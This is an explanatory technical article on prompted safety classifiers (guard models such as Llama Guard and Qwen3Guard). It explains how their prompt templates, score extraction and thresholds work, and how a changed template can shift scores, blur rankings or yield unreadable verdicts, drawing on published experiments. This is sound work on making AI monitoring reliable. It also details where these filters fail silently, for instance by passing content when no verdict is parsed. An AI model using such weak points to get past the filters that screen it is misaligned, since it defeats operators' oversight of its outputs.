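# Keeping a safety classifier's prompt identical in training, evaluation and deployment

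## What is a prompted guard model, and what does its framing consist of?

A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and that an operator runs as a filter around another language model. Software usually wraps the text in instructions that state the task, list the kinds of content that count as unsafe, mark where the text begins and ends, and prescribe the form of the answer. The framing is everything in the guard's input except the content under review. The template is the text or code that produces the framing and inserts the content. A guard model is one kind of judge, which is any language model used to rate content, whether or not it was trained to do so.

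In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) further trained Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Other developers followed this approach with their own guards, and *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on training guards with compressed conversations, describes it as the dominant approach in safety classification.

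An operator can put the guard in front of the main model to screen requests, or behind it to screen replies. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card (published description) for the fourth generation of its guard, input filtering stops unsafe content before the main model responds. Output filtering lets the main model answer a bad request harmlessly, so the user loses the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised refusals more. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* that screening requests is not enough, because a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can draw a reply that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. They write, without citing a count, that most production deployments now have guards on both sides. In either position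 the guard only supplies a signal, and the application decides whether to stop the reply, replace it or send it to review.

### Classifiers that read only the content

Older moderation tools have little or no framing. The Perspective API, built by Google's Jigsaw unit for online comments, takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each category on a set list. The last layer of such a classifier, its output head, has one slot per category, and training fixes what each slot means. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small, newer classifier that detects attempts to subvert a model's instructions. It takes a bare string and returns a label, "benign" or "malicious". Operators still have to split long inputs into pieces of at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments), but Meta notes that, unlike Llama Guard, the model needs no specific prompt structure.

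A prompted guard model takes its policy from its input instead of having it built into its weights. Inan and colleagues count this as one of several advantages over older tools, each of which enforces a fixed policy. An operator can edit the categories without retraining, and one model can classify both requests and replies because rewording the instructions switches the task. However, the classification now also depends on how the prompt is worded.

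The two designs overlap. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with one variant that treats classification as instruction-following and another that has a classification head for every token, for use while a reply is still streaming. HaloGuard 2.0 also has a head, but Lenin and colleagues feed it the user's prompt together with the reply, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on the question. This input still needs a layout that separates prompt from reply, so a head removes the answer format from the framing but may leave the rest in place.

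### The Llama Guard 4 template, part by part

A guard's native template is the one its developer trained it with or publishes for it. Meta publishes the template for Llama Guard 4 in its documentation.

The rendered prompt opens and closes with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure. At the start, one token marks the beginning of the prompt and a pair encloses the role name "user". At the end, one token closes the user's turn and a pair encloses the role name "assistant", after which the guard writes its verdict. The guard therefore receives everything in between as a single user message, even when the content under review is an AI system's reply.

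The task line comes next and instructs the guard to check for unsafe content in either 'User' or 'Agent' messages, the only two values allowed in the template's role slot. These capitalized labels refer to roles in the conversation under review, not to the outer "user" and "assistant" roles of the chat format.

The category list is the policy text, the part of the framing that defines what counts as unsafe. It runs from "S1: Violent Crimes" to "S14: Code Interpreter Abuse" between an opening and a closing tag in capital letters. Meta offers one version with only the category names and another with a description under each name. Two teams will end up with different strings if one copies the policy from the model card and the other from the documentation. The model card words the same fourteen categories somewhat differently ("Sex-Related Crimes" where the documentation has "Sex Crimes"), and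 the documentation's description of S9, on weapons of mass destruction, is missing its first letter and begins "I models should not".

A second pair of tags encloses the conversation, where each message follows the label User or Agent. Meta notes that these tags are ordinary text, not special tokens. The answer instruction comes next and limits the assessment to the last message of the chosen role. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line should list the codes of the violated categories.

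The table shows shortened versions of both renderings. Its harmless question, how to kill a process in Linux, comes from the example code in *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's model card for a model of the previous generation.

| Part of the prompt | When the guard judges the request | When the guard judges the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opening special tokens | Start of prompt, role "user" | The same |
| Task line | Check 'User' messages | Check 'Agent' messages |
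| Category list | S1 to S14 | The same |
| Conversation | One line, labelled User, with the question about Linux | The same line, then one labelled Agent with the advice to use the kill command |
| Answer instruction | Assess only the last User | Assess only the last Agent |
| Closing special tokens | End of turn, role "assistant" | The same |
| Correct answer | safe | safe |

When the guard classifies a reply instead of a request, the role label changes in two places and the conversation gains a line containing the reply. Meta requires the prompt to leave out the reply when the guard classifies the request, and to include both when it classifies the reply, since the request then serves as context.

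Most developers never type this text themselves. Their code passes a list of messages to the chat template, which is code that comes with the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and turns the list into one token sequence. Developers who copy the text by hand will find small discrepancies between the generic template and the worked example further down the same documentation page. The task line in the example has "according our safety policy" where the template has "according to our safety policy". The example also adds the word "message" to the answer instruction and omits the blank line before it. Meta does not state which version matches the training data.

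The templates differ more across versions and developers. Meta's template for the first Llama Guard has six categories, O1 to O6, each with a list of what the AI should not do and what it can do, and its answer instruction does not single out the last message. Meta's template for Llama Guard 3 is almost the same as the one for version 4 but uses different special tokens around the role names. Meta describes version 4 as a drop-in replacement for the larger version 3 models. That can be true for code that calls the chat template, but a prompt string pasted into an application for version 3 would have the wrong special tokens for version 4. NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, for its Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, keeps the two pairs of tags but has 23 categories and specifies JSON, a structured data format, for the answer. Code S9 means indiscriminate weapons in Meta's list and personal data in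 NVIDIA's.

### From the output to a verdict

The prompt only partly determines the outcome. The guard computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts these probabilities into a verdict in one of two ways.

The software that calls the guard can let it generate an answer, then parse the text for the verdict. The result then depends on the decoding settings, which determine how each next token is picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In *Tutorial*, a guide for other users of Llama Guard 3, LuisVasquezBSC points out that if "unsafe" has a probability of 60%, repeated sampling on the same content will return "unsafe" on some runs and "safe" on others. Meta's example code for Llama Guard 4 switches sampling off and stops after ten tokens. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*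 documents a wrapper that fills in the template and has the guard generate "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes.

If the parser finds no valid verdict, the result is a parse failure, and the operator needs a rule for whether to treat it as safe, unsafe or missing. When Inan and colleagues gave the same kind of task to plain Llama 2, without guard training, it produced only malformed answers. They set its area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) to zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard on the same dataset.

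The other way is to ignore the generated text and read the probability of "unsafe" at the position where the verdict should be. Inan's team read it from the first token, which works because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in the tokenizer they used. Meta recommends the first token too in its model card for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 begins its answer with a blank line, as LuisVasquezBSC noticed, so the first position holds whitespace and the verdict comes one token later. The tutorial fixes this by appending the blank line to the prompt, and the Linux exchange then gets a score of about 0.00004. Mistakes at this step raise no error message. In ctdfuji's thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, one reply shows 39257 as the token ID of "unsafe". A later reply swaps two digits and looks up 39527, which would return the probability of some other token.

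The last step compares the score with a threshold. One reply in that thread proposes 0.5. Lenin and colleagues' streaming guard fires when a single token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70.

### Notation and measures

Let x be the content, T the template and T(x) the full token sequence that the guard receives. The score s(x; T) is the probability of "unsafe" given T(x), and the filter flags x if s(x; T) is at least the threshold τ. Decoding settings, token position, parser and τ are not part of T, so a comparison of two templates isolates the effect of the template only if all of these stay the same.

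A guard is trained, evaluated and deployed, and a mismatch is a change of T between any two of these stages. The effect depends on which stages differ. If a team trains with one template but evaluates and deploys with another, the measured result may be lower than it could have been, but it still describes the deployed filter. If the template changes only at deployment, the published result was measured on a different filter from the one in use.

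Recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Together, the two rates are the filter's operating point. Lowering τ never reduces either rate. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on English replies. If those rates held on 10,000 replies, 100 of them unsafe, the filter would flag 69 unsafe replies and 1,089 safe ones.

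A guard model's operating point depends on the test set as well as the model. Llama Guard 3's model card reports a recall of about 93% and a false-positive rate of 4% on English replies. The Llama Guard 4 card reports differences from version 3 that imply rates of about 65% and 14% for the older model on that card's test set. To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter therefore has to keep the model and data fixed and vary only the prompt. The cross-prompt range is the highest result minus the lowest.

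### Changes that should alter verdicts and changes that should not

Some changes to T are intentional. For example, a medical service might delete category S6, Specialized Advice, from the policy text. The guard should then classify as safe the replies about dosage that used to count as unsafe. If it kept flagging them, it would be failing to follow its instructions. But adding or removing "to" before "our safety policy" should not change any verdict.

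Inan and colleagues built both expectations into their training data. In some examples they removed every category that the content violated and changed the label to "safe". In others they removed only categories that the content did not violate and kept the label. They also shuffled the category numbers, and changed the expected answers to match, so that the model would not memorise the format. They report no comparable variation of the task line or the answer instruction.

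Some changes fall in between. A team that replaces the bare category names with Meta's longer descriptions may think the policy is unchanged, but the descriptions settle borderline questions that the names leave open, so some verdicts may change for good reason. The team can distinguish these changes from errors in an evaluation only if the people who labelled the test data used the same policy text that the guard was given.

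On Hugging Face, a site where Meta and many others publish models, the user dev7halo asked in *Why do I get results without filling out the prompt?* why Llama Guard gave good results on a bare question, without the prompt from training. An account marked as Meta's replied that the exact training prompt "is likely to give the best results", but that the model would also generalise to variations of the prompt, and even to a plain conversation format, because Meta had trained it specifically for this task.

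The reply includes no measurements. It says the model produces "relevant outputs" on variations of the prompt, which is a weak claim because a guard can answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time and still change its verdict on many items. It is also uncertain whether dev7halo had left the prompt out. In Meta's example for Llama Guard 3, the developer passes only the conversation, and the chat template adds the full native prompt without the developer seeing it. If dev7halo's code resembled that example, the good results are not evidence of how the model performs on variations.

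## Why can a change in the framing change the verdict?

A developer fine-tunes a guard on labelled examples, adjusting the weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, writes out the objective for training with a single template per dataset. For a guard with one training template, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | T_train(xᵢ)),

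where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a piece of content and yᵢ for its correct answer. No other template appears in the formula. Suppose that an adjustment to the weights leaves every probability under T_train as it was but alters the probabilities under another template, T′. The loss stays the same, so training does nothing to prevent the adjustment, and s(x; T′) is whatever the weights happen to produce.

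Developers can also restrict the loss to the answer. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), a paper on a system that forecasts reactions to product and policy changes, computes the loss only on the tokens that the model should generate. The framing then affects training only as context for the answer. If the framing is the same in every example, it carries no information about which answer is correct.

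Training can therefore produce a guard whose output depends almost entirely on the content, or one that classifies well only when the familiar tokens surround the content. Both can reach the same training loss, and both can get the same test result if the test uses T_train. An operator therefore can't tell from a good result under T_train which kind of guard it is.

The training loss penalises errors on any prompt variation that the developer includes in the training data, such as the removed and renumbered categories in Llama Guard's examples. If the wording stays the same throughout training, the classifier can handle a different wording only by generalising.

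### What a guard inherits from its base model

Generalisation can help a lot, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already processed the same requests in many wordings. The same weights process the content under both templates. If fine-tuning strengthens the link between instructions for building a weapon and the token "unsafe", that link will probably still work when the task line changes. Language models trained on tasks written as instructions can also perform tasks that were not in their training data, which would be impossible if they learned only the exact prompts.

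The base model's answers vary with format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. For each task they sampled ten formats that differed only in features such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76 points. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning did not remove the gap. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least two points, a different format reversed that lead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

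Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, extended the test to 21 models and to methods meant to make prompting more reliable. On four text classification datasets, a poor template could reduce even the strongest models to random guessing. They found no separators or label phrases that always did badly, and the best template sometimes combined parts that were weak individually. The best templates for one model did not consistently work well for another, even within the same family, so an operator cannot assume that wording that works for one guard will work for its successor.

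Both studies used prompts with worked examples and models that are now old, but the problem persists in later work. Sadrieh's review cites a result by Cao and colleagues that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but had a slightly higher standard deviation across prompts (0.156 versus 0.133). Sadrieh also found substantial variation between phrasings in experiments on four models from two families. Judges not trained for the task are affected too, including vision-language models whose scores vary with the wording of the prompt.

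### Models trained on one format

Fine-tuning on a single format can make a model either less or more dependent on the prompt. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 language model on tasks that came with a definition and worked examples, then tested it on four collections written in other formats. On average, 4.6% of its answers matched the reference exactly. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the test prompts in the training format, the same weights reached 36.3%.

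The change in format probably does not account for all of that gain. Conversion could add worked examples that the original prompts lacked, and these contain information about the task. Even a crude set of rules reached 34.3% by copying matching fields, leaving others blank and filling the example slot with random training items. Exact matching also gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form. Still, the experiment shows that weights that look useless in one format can work reasonably well in another.

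Fine-tuned judges are a closer comparison for guards. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four models that other teams had trained to grade or compare answers. They concluded that training on one task with a fixed template turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". As evidence, they trained a much smaller conventional classifier on the same data. It performed about as well as the judges on most of the test sets, and its verdicts agreed more with the judges' verdicts than with GPT-4's.

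New instructions had little effect on some of the judges. On ToxicChat, a toxicity detection dataset, the judge Auto-J was 87.4% accurate with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% accurate with its original prompt about answer quality. Two other judges, JudgeLM and PandaLM, kept their trained output format even when prompted to explain their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges have lost the general ability to follow instructions. But in their own results, adapting the prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench, a safety dataset, from 71.8% to 86.9%.

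The team also added two to four worked examples to the prompt and ran both seven-billion-parameter judges on PandaLM's test set. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's stayed at 69.0%. Overfitting to the template may not explain all of JudgeLM's drop, because GPT-4, which wasn't trained on either template, also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%. Even so, the training objective would lead one to expect such a difference between the two judges. It doesn't determine how a model behaves under a new prompt, so similar models can behave very differently.

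A classifier can respond too weakly to its framing. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama Guard models to classify replies, but replaced every reply with a single space. A blank reply should be safe whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless requests and only 16.4% after harmful ones. The request still strongly influenced the verdict, even though the model was instructed to assess the reply.

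### When scores shift or overlap

A new template can change a guard's results in four ways:

- All scores move up or down together.
- The scores of safe and unsafe items move closer together, so that they overlap more.
- Individual items change order, even if the overall distributions stay the same.
- The model stops giving a valid verdict.

Several of these can happen at once, but an operator can repair only the common shift by moving the threshold.

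A calculation with made-up numbers shows the difference between a shift and an overlap. It uses log-odds, which are easier to work with than probabilities. If p is the probability of "unsafe" when "safe" and "unsafe" are the only options, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They equal 0 when p is 0.5 and rise with p, so items rank in the same order by log-odds as by p.

Suppose that under the training template, the guard's log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for unsafe items and −2 for safe items. The table shows the results for this guard under two other templates. ROC-AUC, in the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it measures ranking independently of any threshold.

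| Template and threshold | Mean, unsafe | Mean, safe | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training template, τ = 0 | 2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| All scores 1.5 lower, τ = 0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 0.998 |
| All scores 1.5 lower, τ = −1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Means closer, τ = 0 | 1 | −1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.921 |
| Means closer, τ = −1 | 1 | −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.921 |
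| Means closer, τ = 1 | 1 | −1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.921 |

If all scores fall by 1.5 and the threshold τ stays at 0, the guard misses almost a third of the unsafe items. It still ranks items exactly as well as before, so moving τ to −1.5 restores the original operating point. As a probability, the threshold drops from 0.5 to about 0.18.

When the means are closer, no threshold restores both the old recall and the old false-positive rate. Lowering τ to −1 restores the recall, but the filter then flags half of all safe items. Raising τ to 1 restores the false-positive rate, but the filter then misses half of the unsafe items. The damage depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread. If a template halved every score, it would also halve the spread, and the ranking would not change.

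On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the two faults produce almost the same accuracy. At τ = 0, the shifted guard is right on 84.6% of items and the overlapping guard on 84.1%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise warns that when a language model reviews recommendations from other systems, its accuracy can change because it distinguishes cases better or because it has become more suspicious, and that a single accuracy figure cannot show which.

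Signal detection theory, originally a theory of how observers detect faint signals, has a separate measure for each. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the recall, FA is the false-positive rate, and z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two groups of scores in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those means. The original guard has d′ = 4 and c = 0. Lowering all scores by 1.5 raises c to 1.5 and leaves d′ unchanged. Moving the means closer together instead cuts d′ to 2 and leaves c at 0.

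In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 chat models. They gave each model the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the remaining variance in c, compared with 8% in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt put refusal first (average c = 0.30) than when it put answering first (0.55). If d′ were 2.4 in both cases, close to the averages they report, the models would refuse 82% of unsafe and 7% of safe requests under the first prompt, and 74% and 4% under the second.

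This suggests that changing a prompt often produces a common shift, but it does not establish that guards behave the same way, because none of the 13 models tested was a guard. The experiment also used prompts that set different priorities, so a change in willingness to refuse was partly intended, whereas rewording a guard's task line has no such purpose. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

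An operator also can't assume that a setting moves only the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The researchers expected it to affect only the threshold, but sensitivity changed too, because temperature also alters the answer that the model generates. A guard that reads its score from fixed label probabilities avoids this problem, because temperature then only divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which rescales the scores without reordering them.

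### Can a blank input reveal the shift?

Running a guard on meaningless content is one way to estimate its built-in leaning. Liu and colleagues gave six guards a single space as the user's request, each with its normal instructions. The probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for the defensive version of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard to 99.5% for WildGuard.

Contextual calibration uses this result as a correction, dividing each label's probability by that label's probability on the blank input. In log-odds, this subtracts the same number from every score, so it can undo a shift shared by all scores, but it cannot separate overlapping scores or restore the order of individual items.

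Liu and colleagues measured how the correction changed calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. For requests, it reduced the average error in five of the six guards, mostly by small amounts, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. For replies, it increased the error in seven of nine guards. A single space is apparently a poor substitute for a reply, which usually comes with a request and runs to several sentences.

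The study kept each guard's template fixed, so it did not test whether the blank-input score tracks a shift from one template to another. Its results still give a reason not to rely on confident scores. Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on one test set of user requests had a confidence above 90%. A prediction at 90% confidence is only 2.2 from the threshold in log-odds, so a shift of 2.5 in the wrong direction would reverse the verdict.

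### When individual items change order

Many verdicts can change while the average stays the same. Suppose a new template leaves both distributions from the calculation unchanged, but an item's position within its group under one template is unrelated to its position under the other. Recall stays at 97.7%. Out of 10,000 unsafe items, the filter misses about 228 under each template, but only about five are missed under both, so about 445 verdicts change. Real templates are unlikely to reorder items this thoroughly, but the example shows why equal recall is weak evidence that two templates are interchangeable.

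Sadrieh measured this kind of variation on general language tasks. On average, 54% of the variability per example came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing helped on some examples and hurt on others. The share exceeded 70% on two tasks, one about whether a statement follows from a text and one about word meanings in context. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. If guards behave similarly, even with the best overall wording a guard will misclassify some examples that it would classify correctly with a different wording.

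No threshold can fix this, because a threshold treats all items with the same score alike. Training on several phrasings addresses the cause more directly, because it includes more templates in the loss. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) draws prompts at random from a varied set during fine-tuning, and reports that the models became more robust across a wide range of prompts, including prompts outside the set.

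Sadrieh's results are more mixed. Training on several phrasings improved average accuracy most, but it did not reliably reduce the variation per example. Conflicting updates may be part of the reason. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their magnitude. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the weights nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Extra training terms that reward consistent outputs helped on the training distribution but not on the test distribution. None of these experiments involved a guard, so the size of the benefit for safety classification is unknown.

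### When the output contains no valid verdict

An example from outside safety is Augur, a system built by a team at PayPal AI that recommends one of five actions for a planned product or policy change: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Khedar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, for this system, then ran the same weights on the same 11 cases with two prompts. The model got eight cases right (73%) with the prompt that the application uses in deployment, and none with a generic request for a verdict.

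Under the generic prompt, the models in this comparison gave answers such as "delay_release" and "rollback". The scoring code counted these as wrong because they are not among the five permitted labels. A more lenient parser could have read "delay_release" as "delay" and might have recovered some correct answers. The 0% therefore reflects both the prompt and the strict scoring, and the model may not have misjudged all 11 cases.

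Eleven cases are too few to measure the size of the effect well. An exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of 11 runs from 39% to 94%. The direction is much less doubtful, since all eight cases where the two results differed went the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Of the three sets of weights Khedar's team compared, this fine-tuned model did best with the service prompt and worst with the generic one. They attribute this to fine-tuning having tied the output format closely to the service prompt.

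They also give a formula that separates invalid answers from bad judgement. If η is the share of outputs outside the permitted set, then

accuracy = (1 − η) × accuracy among valid answers.

Accuracy can therefore never exceed 1 − η, the share of valid answers, however good the model's judgement is. Their smallest fine-tuned model gave valid answers in only 15 of 50 cases and got three of those right, so its accuracy was 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. Before fine-tuning, the same model had scored 46% with no invalid answers. This happened under the service prompt, so a high rate of invalid output does not by itself prove a prompt mismatch.

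In a further experiment, the team added text to the service prompt that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B rose from 62% to 78% on 50 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model without this fine-tuning, rose from 46% to 80%. This removed the fine-tuned model's lead. Qwen's answers were valid under both prompts, so its gain came from different choices among the five actions. The addition changed the policy text, which is supposed to affect verdicts.

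Guards can fail in the same way if their answers fall outside the expected labels, and some stop classifying altogether under an unfamiliar template. A system that reads probabilities instead of generated text will not register a parse failure when this happens. Suppose that the guard is about to write something else and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.003 and "safe" 0.001. Software that reads the probability of "unsafe" directly gets 0.003 and lets the content through. Software that first rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, as Liu and colleagues did in their calibration study, gets 0.75 and flags the content at a threshold of 0.5. Both numbers look like ordinary scores, although 99.6% of the probability is on tokens that are not verdicts.

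## How much do guard models lose when they are given a different template?

The experiments described so far mostly gave new prompts to general language models or to judges that grade answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested released guard models with different templates. Young chose five of the ten guards from the main experiment, each from a different developer, and ran each with seven templates. Six templates followed the native formats of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Nemotron and Prompt Guard, and the seventh was a minimal generic prompt. Young ran each of the 35 combinations once on the same 1,445 English prompts. A rule-based parser converted the answers to "refuse" or "allow", and accuracy is the share that matched the label.

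The table shows accuracy in percent. The averages over the other six templates are calculated from Young's results.

| Guard | Native template | Average of the other six | Highest | Lowest | Cross-prompt range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 85.8 | 86.4 | 86.8 (ShieldGemma template) | 85.8 (native) | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 (ShieldGemma) | 81.1 (native) | 1.2 |
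| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.2 | 60.1 | 62.4 (ShieldGemma) | 59.1 (Nemotron, Prompt Guard) | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 61.1 (Granite Guardian) | 54.3 (ShieldGemma) | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 63.2 | 60.8 | 69.3 (Prompt Guard) | 48.6 (generic) | 20.7 |

The cross-prompt range overstates what an operator loses by leaving the native template, because it is the gap between the best and worst templates. The largest loss relative to the native template was 14.6 points for ShieldGemma, 6.1 for Nemotron and 1.1 for Llama Guard. The average loss across the six other templates was under three points for every guard.

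None of the five guards did best with its native template, and the two strongest did worst with it. This is weak evidence against native templates. If the seven templates were ranked at random for each guard, there would be a 46% chance that the native one came first for none of the five. The chance that it came last for both of the strongest guards would be only about 2%, but the differences behind that result are tiny.

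The small ranges for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian may be noise. Young sampled the answers at a low temperature, and the native results in the template test differ from those in the main experiment by 0.1 to 0.8 points. If the prompts were the same both times, those differences are noise, and seven runs of a single template would typically spread over about 0.9 points. The ranges for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian are barely larger than that. ShieldGemma's range of 20.7 points, or about 300 prompts, is far larger than noise can explain.

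### Better ranking or a lower threshold?

A guard can score higher on this test without separating harmful from harmless prompts any better. Young's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the counts by category add up to 1,445 (935 harmful and 510 harmless), which fits the reported accuracies. On those counts, a filter that flagged everything would score 64.7%. Llama Guard and Nemotron scored below that under all seven templates, and ShieldGemma beat it under only two.

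Because so many of the prompts are harmful, a template can raise a guard's accuracy just by making it stricter. In the main experiment, ShieldGemma flagged 44.9% of the harmful prompts and 5.7% of the harmless ones. In the signal detection model from the previous section, these rates give d′ = 1.45 and c = 0.85. The table keeps d′ at 1.45 and changes only the criterion, c.

| Criterion c | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy on Young's mix |
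|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 21% | 1% | 48.6% |
| 0.85 (main experiment) | 45% | 6% | 62.3% |
| 0.51 | 58% | 11% | 69.3% |
| −0.42 | 87% | 38% | 78% |

Shifting every score by the same amount, about one standard deviation, would reproduce the full gap between ShieldGemma's worst and best templates without changing how the items rank. The last row shows that such a shift could also have brought the guard to 78%, but it would then have flagged more than a third of harmless prompts. Young reports only accuracy for each template, so the actual operating points are unknown, and some of the difference could come from worse ranking or unreadable answers. But an operator could not conclude from the 69.3% that Prompt Guard's template suits ShieldGemma better than its own.

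The templates also contained different policies, so some verdicts should have changed. Young does not print the seven templates, and the Prompt Guard one is particularly hard to reconstruct because Meta's Prompt Guard 2 takes a bare string and has no instructions to copy. If Young wrote instructions for it, they probably concerned jailbreaks, which are attempts to subvert a model's instructions and are what Prompt Guard detects. About 700 of the 935 harmful prompts come from two jailbreak collections. ShieldGemma may have done best with this template because its policy matched the labels.

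Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used the larger of the two collections in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* and point out that its labels mark whether a post is a jailbreak, not whether its content is harmful. Some posts only describe a persona for the model to adopt and contain no harmful request. A guard whose policy lists harmful topics such as weapons or fraud would be right to classify such a post as safe, but Young's scoring counts that as an error.

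### Did the new templates replace the old ones?

Qwen3Guard may also have been stable because it received its native instructions in every condition. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an input with a task definition, a policy, a list of categories, the conversation and the required output format. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, the guard's chat template contains the classification instructions, so developers need to supply only the user's prompt. In example code from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, the four-billion-parameter version receives a single user message and returns a severity and a category. Qwen's announcement describes the chat template as "specifically optimized for safety classification tasks".

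The meaning of Young's result depends on how the code built the input. There are at least three possibilities.

- The code put the foreign template and the content into a user message, then called the chat template. Qwen3Guard then received its native instructions with a second set of instructions inside the text it had to classify. The test would have measured whether clutter around the content matters.
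- The code put the foreign template into a system message, and the chat template dropped it. All seven inputs would then have been identical, and the range of 1.0 points would be noise.
- The code bypassed the chat template. Qwen3Guard then really did work equally well under seven different framings.

Young's paper does not establish which of these happened. Young writes that the models ran in their default configurations with model-specific system prompts, which hints that they used the chat template. An example answer from Qwen3Guard is ambiguous, because it begins with "Safety: Unsafe", as in the native format, but continues with a sentence of explanation instead of a line of categories. The example may be a paraphrase. Even the raw answers would not be conclusive, since some fine-tuned judges keep their trained output format under new instructions, as JudgeLM and PandaLM did. Only the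 guard's input tokens would show whether the native instructions were present, and Young publishes neither these nor the code.

The paper does not discuss whether Granite Guardian's chat template also inserts instructions. If it does, the same doubt applies to that guard. The stability in the table may therefore be an artefact for both guards.

This kind of error is easy to make. Alderete and colleagues planned to test variations of the framing around the prompt for their own classifiers, but their scoring code also wrapped each variation in the original framing. They discovered the mistake after the runs and left the results out. They had not kept the weights, so repeating the test would have required retraining the classifiers.

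### Answers that contain no verdict

Nemotron's range of 6.8 points may come mostly from unreadable outputs rather than changes in its judgement. Young's parser found no classification in between 13% and 21% of its outputs in the template test. Young takes this as a sign that the guard struggles with instructions in an unfamiliar format.

The accuracies apparently count unreadable outputs as wrong. Young reports that another guard in the main experiment, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, allowed 12.5% of the harmful prompts and blocked 49.9%. The other 37.6% presumably had no readable verdict, compared with only 8.6% of the harmless prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, the guard's miss rate is 51%, which makes sense if unreadable outputs count as allowed. The guard therefore misses an eighth or half of the harmful prompts, depending on whether the software blocks or allows prompts when it finds no verdict.

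Nemotron's scores fit this explanation. If it were right on 70% of the outputs that the parser can read, its accuracy would be 60.9% with 13% of outputs unreadable and 55.3% with 21% unreadable. The actual scores run from 54.3% to 61.1%. Variation in the share of unreadable outputs could therefore account for most of the range even if the guard's judgement stayed the same. This remains a conjecture because Young does not give that share for each template.

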